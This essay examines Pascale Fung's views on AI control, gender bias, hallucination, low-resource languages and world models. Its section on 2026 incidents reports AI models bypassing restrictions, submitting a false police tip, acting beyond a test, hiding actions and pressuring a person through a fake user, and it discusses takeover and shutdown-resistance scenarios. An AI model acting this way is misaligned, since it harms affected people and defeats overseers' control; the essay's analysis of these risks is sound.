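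Fung argued that when people describe a machine as having decided to do harm, they borrow from science fiction and overlook human agency, by which she meant that people decide what to build, what it does and how to limit it. She compared AI to cars, which a visitor from the sixteenth century might take for magical beings, though nobody today thinks a car has agency.

Fung is right about responsibility, and companies have already tried the excuse she warned about. When Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a refund, the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

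Being responsible for something is different from being able to control it. BP was responsible for the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but it needed 87 days to stop the flow, even though people had drilled the well and it had no will of its own. With AI the gap can be wider, because developers train a system and then find out what it does. In 2015 Fung wrote that machines could not be intentionally malicious "if we don't build them that way". In 2019 she recounted how Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016, had picked up sexist and racist language from Twitter users. Tay became abusive even though Microsoft had not built it to be, and it presumably had no intentions.

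Fung therefore uses "intention" in two senses. The first is wanting something as people do, with feeling, which a machine would need in order to return affection. The second is continuing towards a goal despite obstacles, which a system could do without feeling. A machine that lacks the first may still be hard to control because it has the second.

### Unintended actions in 2026

Evidence of this second kind of behaviour has since come from AI companies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which its Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed token or fee requirements for accessing data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.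 Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

In one of them, on 18 July, Anthropic had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip claiming it might have seen someone. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

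The false tip fits Fung's view fairly well, because people wrote incomplete instructions and better ones might have prevented it. Most of the other cases fit less well. Anthropic attributed them to "persistence", meaning that Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In those cases, people had already built the kind of lock that Fung recommended, but it did not stop Claude.

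In a test, the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The same test appears to have become a central example for Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI models on people's ratings of their answers and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported that Christiano told an audience in Toronto that November that the agent had treated a human as an obstacle, hidden what it had done and used a fake second user to pressure that person. He said this happened because training rewards a high score, which is different from wanting to help. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on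 neural networks underlies modern AI, said at the same event that nobody knows how to keep an AI more intelligent than humans under control, and compared the problem to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

Christiano defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and people who want to stop them are as powerless as one person against the US military. He put the risk within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*), and the risk for the next year alone nearer 10% than 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). These are one expert's judgements, and there are no past takeovers to check them against. The test results are much firmer evidence, but they show only that present models sometimes break out of the limits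 people set, which is far short of a takeover.

Fung claims that people can always interrupt a system and that governance is the harder part. Christiano also challenges this view in his lectures, though he accepted, in effect, that interruption would fail because of governance. In a lecture reported by Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he said that an AI system resisting a shutdown could recruit human allies and confuse the public about whether the AI, the government or a company was to blame. People might then disagree about whether to shut the system down, even if the off-switch worked.

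### What Fung could reply

She could answer that people made the decisive choices in all of these cases. The British institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models were off. People then took back control when the institute stopped enabling internet access by default in such tests and Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). In a September assessment of earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that its models had never strayed from trying to solve their assigned exercises, and had sometimes tried to stop.

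Christiano's own proposal also supports Fung's position. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft. He admitted that few people share this view, but thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to one. He was appealing to human agency, as Fung did when she said that people can decide "what to build and what not to build". On this reading, she is claiming that people can keep control if they refuse to build what they cannot control.

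This is a much better position than "We built them. We can control them", but it makes control depend on a decision that nobody has yet taken. Her "we" includes researchers at competing companies in competing countries, who could each decide to stop but may expect the others to carry on. Careless test conditions also do not explain all the incidents. When Anthropic edited the record of one September case to make it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, the model still took offensive actions while acknowledging that real harm was more likely.

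### Who builds the machines

If people decide what machines are like, it matters who those people are. Fung has argued since at least 2019 that AI has a gender problem, in the products and in who makes them. Voice assistants and companion robots usually have a female voice or form. Robots that carry loads or rescue people tend to look like muscular men, although their work doesn't require it.

In her 2019 article, Fung traced the female voices of digital assistants partly to the call centres of the 1990s, when psychologists at a leading speech technology company concluded that callers preferred a woman's voice when they wanted help. Designers then gave assistants a submissive, cheerful manner. Her team tested submissive, neutral and authoritative personalities for Zara and found no clear preference for the submissive one. They gave Zara a feminist personality and designed it to detect sexist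 remarks and answer back.

Zara's replies became sharper, but she was still a sympathetic female listener. The test gave a reason to drop her submissive manner, but it did not compare female characters with male or neutral ones. Her successor, Nora, was also female, and in the 2022 interview Fung counted both as examples of the habit she was criticising. Letting users choose the voice, as Fung noted Apple does with Siri, avoids making the choice for everyone, although the default still matters if few people change it.

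Fung attributes the lack of women in the field mostly to money. She recalled that women's share of computer science peaked in the mid-1980s, just as Apple and Microsoft were making the young male founder famous. Investors then looked for the next Steve Jobs and funded more men, which produced more male successes to imitate. By her account, the number of women did not fall, but many more men entered the field once it became lucrative. In 2017, 88% of a sample of researchers at three AI conferences were men.

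She wrote that women lead only 1–2% of the startups that receive venture capital, even though companies led by women make "200% returns". The first figure is broadly plausible. The Innovator's *Mind The Gap* (2019) reports that all-male founding teams received 93% of the money raised by venture-backed companies in Europe in 2018, and the remaining 7% includes mixed teams. The returns figure is harder to use because she gave no period or comparison. If it is right, it may partly reflect investors' bias, since investors who demand more proof from women than from men will fund only the strongest women, whose companies should then do better than average.

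In 2022 Fung saw more young women starting doctorates in AI, drawn by its effects on health care and society. It is unclear whether more jobs for women have followed. Whiting (2025) reported in *What to know about AI and the gender gap* that speakers at a 2025 World Economic Forum meeting were still discussing how women were missing out on work in the AI sector, and that women were also more likely than men to lose their jobs to generative AI.

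## Reliable systems, more languages and the move to world models

Fung maintains that people can control what they build. In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, she and Etienne divide the work of doing so into governance, such as deciding whether a chatbot may pass itself off as human, and design, meaning the system's methods and architecture. They want ethical principles in both.

They also explained why this is hard. Older expert systems followed rules that people had written, so a programmer could add another. They said it is "nearly impossible to incorporate explicit ethical standards" into modern systems, because these learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. Engineers cannot, in their example, simply write a moral rule into a self-driving car.

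This is a little too strong, because engineers can put ordinary code around a learned system, such as a speed limit that it cannot override. Rules like "do not endanger pedestrians" are harder, since the car must first have learned what a pedestrian is and what endangers one.

### Hallucination

Fung's group mostly worked less directly, by defining a fault precisely enough to measure it and then trying to reduce it. Its best-known subject is hallucination, fluent output from a language model that is false or unsupported by its source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a news article reporting that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the article. If the summary adds that China has begun trials of a Covid-19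 vaccine, the hallucination is extrinsic, because the article neither supports nor contradicts the claim, which may even be true. Researchers still used these two categories three years later, for example in *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025).

Part of the cause is the training data. If developers train a summariser on articles paired with summaries that contain facts the articles don't, it learns to add facts.

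Ji and colleagues treat hallucination as a safety problem, since an invented instruction in a machine-translated medicine leaflet could threaten a patient's life. A hospital could require a nurse to check every translation, but hallucinated text reads as naturally as the rest, and a nurse who could easily check the translation would have little need for it. Rules about how people use a system therefore work much better if the system makes fewer mistakes.

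Ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, the group published one of the first broad tests of it, *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity* (Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2023). They used 23 data sets covering eight common language tasks. ChatGPT averaged 63.41% across ten kinds of reasoning, and they called it an unreliable reasoner. It was better at deduction, which draws conclusions from given premises, than at induction, which finds a general rule from examples. It also produced more extrinsic hallucinations, drawn from its training, because it had no external source to consult. Fung presented the results in a public talk, *CAIRE Seminar*, and described improvements that she thought would make such systems more reliable and trustworthy.

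Those scores are out of date, because current models reason far better and many can search the web before answering. But models still invent facts. In September 2025 OpenAI published results for two of its smaller models on short factual questions, without web access. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and only 26% wrongly, because it declined to answer about half the questions. Ranking the two by correct answers alone would put o4-mini first, even though it is less reliable.

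Fung worked on a related problem at Meta, where in 2025 she and her colleagues found that how confident a model sounds only moderately matches its actual uncertainty. They reduced confident false answers by about 30% by adjusting the internal feature that governs the model's tone. Both results support her view that developers can build part of a system's honesty into its design, although neither came close to eliminating false answers.

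### Languages with little data

Bang and colleagues also found that ChatGPT understood languages in non-Latin scripts better than it wrote them. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (2023), a separate study, tested ChatGPT on seven tasks in 37 languages and found that it did worse than earlier models.

A low-resource language has too little digital text or speech to train AI systems well. The software that splits text into pieces for a model has usually been trained on mostly English data, so it splits rarer languages into more pieces, which makes them slower and more expensive to process. Developers also have fewer tests in these languages, so they may not notice problems.

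Fung describes her work on Asian and African languages as a response to linguistic bias. Much of it concerns Indonesia, where people speak about 700 languages. With Indonesian partners, her group helped build IndoNLU (2020), which combines 12 tests for Indonesian with models trained on about four billion words. NusaX (2022) contains the same sentences in ten of the country's regional languages, including Javanese and Buginese. When the group tested ChatGPT on sentences from NusaX, ChatGPT was much less accurate at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative in Buginese than in English or Indonesian. The group also recorded about ten hours of conversation in Hong Kong in which people switch between Mandarin and English.

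The gap has narrowed since then. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 answered about 90% of a set of translated exam questions correctly in Spanish and about 80% in Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria. But the set covers only 14 languages, not including Buginese, and the size of the gap is unknown for languages that have no test.

This linguistic bias can also widen inequality between countries. If AI works badly in a country's languages, fewer people there use it, companies have less reason to improve it, and the country produces less of the data that later models need. Public data sets like NusaX help break this cycle, though they cannot make a small market profitable.

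*Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025), a Meta paper on AI in avatars, smart glasses and robots, suggests extending wearable assistants to unwritten languages and to people who cannot read or write. A device that sees and listens could be much more useful to these users than a chatbot. The device also needs to understand its surroundings, and Fung now works mainly on that problem.

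### What "controllable and safe" means

AMI Labs describes its aim as AI that understands the real world, remembers, plans, and is "controllable and safe". The basis for this is a world model, a term companies use loosely. Yann LeCun, AMI Labs' chair and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, uses it to mean something that lets an AI system "predict the consequences of its own actions", as O'Brien (2026) reported in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot asked to pass a fragile cup carefully, which requires the model to also estimate things the robot cannot observe directly.

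Fung and colleagues describe planning with such a model roughly as follows:

1. The system turns what its cameras see into a compact, abstract description of the scene.
2. For each possible series of actions, the world model predicts the descriptions that would follow.
3. A cost function scores each predicted future, for example by how far it ends from the goal.
4. The planner chooses the series with the lowest cost, carries out only the first step, looks again and repeats the process.

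If *z* is the description of the scene, *a* an action and *P* the world model, each prediction is *z*ₜ₊₁ = *P*(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ). The planner searches for the actions that bring the final *z* as close as possible to the goal. AMI Labs says planning is "subject to safety guardrails", which in this scheme would mean that the planner rejects any series of actions whose predicted states break a limit.

Suppose a robot is bringing a glass of water to a woman at a table. Its makers have set two limits: it must stay at least 10 cm from her arm and must not tilt the glass more than 10 degrees. With invented numbers, its choices might be:

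| Plan | Predicted time | Closest distance to her arm | Largest tilt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across, fast | 3 seconds | 4 cm | 8° | Rejected, too close |
| Around her, fast | 4 seconds | 15 cm | 20° | Rejected, spills |
| Around her, slowly | 7 seconds | 15 cm | 5° | Chosen |

The robot's choice can depend on whether the guardrail is a firm limit or just another term in the cost function. Fung and colleagues allow for penalties in that function. If each second adds one point and breaking a limit adds three, the first plan totals six points and the other two total seven each, so the robot chooses the first and reaches past the woman's arm. The phrase "subject to" suggests that AMI Labs intends firm limits.

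This design partly addresses the problem Fung and Etienne raised in 2021. The world model learns from data, but people can write the goal and limits separately and change a limit without retraining the model. However, the robot still has to recognise an arm and estimate its distance, and it learned to do both from data. It is therefore still difficult to write rules into the robot's perception and predictions, though less so into its choices.

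### Physical and mental worlds

In July 2026 Fung gave the first invited talk at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, titled *Towards AI Agents In the Real World*. According to her biography there, she turned to world models after studying hallucination. In the talk, which Leiphone published in an edited Chinese translation as *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, she said that language models learn about the world second-hand, from what people have written about it. They also learn by predicting the next piece of text, which she called the wrong objective for physical tasks. AMI Labs' models instead predict an abstract description and ignore unpredictable details.

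Fung said that hallucination in text may be relatively harmless because a reader can deal with it afterwards, whereas in a robot it can cause a collision. She is right about robots, but her view of text is hard to reconcile with her group's own warning about medicine leaflets.

Her evidence was a series of tests on which people did much better than general-purpose AI models. On PhysBench, a set of 10,000 questions about the physical world, people scored 95.9% and no model reached 52%. On PAI-Bench, which uses videos from robotics and driving, the scores were 93.2% and about 65%. But one of the models in the talk, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, so the newest models may be closer to people than she suggested. Fung's own team built another of the tests, WorldPrediction, and Meta researchers built IntPhys 2. On IntPhys 2, the kind of world model she favours beat the general-purpose models but still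 did worse than people. The results give stronger support to her claim that language models were weak in this area than to her proposed remedy.

Fung also wants AI to model what she calls the mental world. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review of the field, credits her and her co-authors with the formal definition of a mental world model. ICML's abstract for her talk mentions people's intentions, attention and context. In the talk, she imagined smart glasses that show a visitor how to use a ticket machine in the Paris metro and don't repeat the instructions at a station the visitor already knows. Modeling the mental world could make an assistant less annoying. It could also make a robot safer, because a robot that can tell someone is about to stand up can keep out of the way.

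The same knowledge is very private. In the 2025 paper, a mental world model covers a person's goals, values, emotions and relationships, and glasses would collect the evidence through video and audio of what the wearer does. Fung and colleagues propose encrypting personal data and keeping it on the device. The device can help improve a company's shared model by sending only the changes it has calculated, but they acknowledge that others can sometimes reconstruct the original data from these. Adding random noise gives stronger protection but may make the model less accurate. They also cite tests in which web agents leaked sensitive information that their task did not require.

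These measures help protect data after a device has collected it, but they do much less for a friend across the table who never agreed to be recorded. Encryption also would not stop the device's assistant from using data about the wearer's mood to sell something. The paper notes that an AI system's emotional language can influence people's behaviour, and recommends transparency, responsible design and perhaps public education. It also suggests that virtual agents could serve as mentors or "even friends", roles that make it harder to keep users aware that they are dealing with a machine.

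### Whether the limits would hold

A planner that obeys its limits is safe only if its predictions are accurate. If the robot with the glass misjudges the position of a loose sleeve, it can plan to stay 15 cm away and still hit the woman's arm. The limits also have to cover the relevant dangers. If the glass holds boiling tea and nobody has written a rule about temperature, the robot may obey every limit and still deliver it to a toddler. Checking the scene again after each step helps correct a misjudged position if the next look is more accurate, but it doesn't make up for a missing rule.

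In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) similarly distinguishes prediction from safety assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system will stay acceptably safe. A model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but engineers also need to know how worsening visibility or a degrading sensor affects safety, and when the vehicle should stop. Zou, a researcher at the University of York, considers world models valuable but notes that their operating assumptions and safety limits are often outside the model. In AMI Labs' approach, this separation is partly deliberate because it lets people set the limits, but somebody then has to show that the model and the limits work together.

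A safety test run in simulation can miss flaws caused by the simulation itself. Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026) describes a self-driving car that trains in a simulated city where wet roads are less slippery than real ones. The car learns to drive too fast in rain and passes its safety test because the test uses the same simulation. The Stanford group found no existing benchmark adequate for approving a world model for safety-critical use. Fei-Fei Li, a member of the group, said leading models get near-perfect scores on simulated tasks while their real-world reliability remains limited. She called for rigorous field tests.

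The IROM Lab at Princeton University is also pursuing world models as the way to build safe, helpful robots. But it favors models that generate video, which Fung considers a less suitable design, so it supports the general idea more than AMI Labs' version. Generated video has one safety advantage, because an engineer can watch a prediction and see that it is wrong. An abstract prediction would first need translating into something a person can check.

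The Stanford group also raises a problem for Fung's hopes of wider inclusion. World models for robots need records of actions and their results, which companies have to produce by running machines in the real world. Few organisations can afford this, and universities and startups may be unable to catch up. A small team of researchers could build NusaX by translating sentences, but such a team could not run a fleet of robots.

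### A commercial stake

Fung's advice on safety now overlaps with the sales argument of her company, AMI Labs. The company raised $1 billion in its first funding round, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). Most world-model companies have little or no revenue (Schenker, 2026, *AI Gets Physical*), so their value depends heavily on confidence that the technology will work and that governments will allow it. AMI Labs is aiming at health care, robotics and industrial control, where regulators could decide how fast it grows.

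Her reputation is also useful to the company. The venture capital firm Serena (2026) introduces her as "a pioneer in human-centered AI" in its description of AMI Labs. When ICML (2026) announced her talk, it listed her company post alongside her expertise in ethical AI and her influence on policy. A biography for the conference Rise of AI, from her time at Meta, adds Saudi Arabia and Singapore to the governments that had invited her as an expert. She would probably benefit if a government that consulted her agreed with her that world models are a safer kind of AI.

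Fung began studying hallucination in 2019 and helped write the survey in 2022, years before she co-founded AMI Labs, so she did not invent the problem to sell a solution. In the 2025 paper, she and her co-authors described a "fundamental flaw" in generative models while Meta was building products on them. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had long held the same view, so the criticism was less rebellious than it may sound. Her work on hallucination and languages is public, and other researchers can check it without trusting her.

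Excluding everyone with a stake would leave governments with few people who know how these systems work. Li, for example, has given useful advice despite having a stake. In August 2026 she called for field tests while running World Labs, which builds world models and agreed the next month to join the chip maker AMD (World Labs, 2026). Her advice is more credible because it would burden her own company. Fung's 2022 call for product warnings and prior approval has the same merit if she still applies it to AMI Labs' products. A company could adopt most of the measures in her 2025 paper voluntarily.

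Fung's comparison with medicine suggests a reasonable division of roles. A drug company explains how its product works and supplies the trial data, but it does not sit on the panel that approves the drug. Governments could likewise ask Fung, with her stake declared, how world models work and where they fail, and let others decide which tests AMI Labs has to pass.
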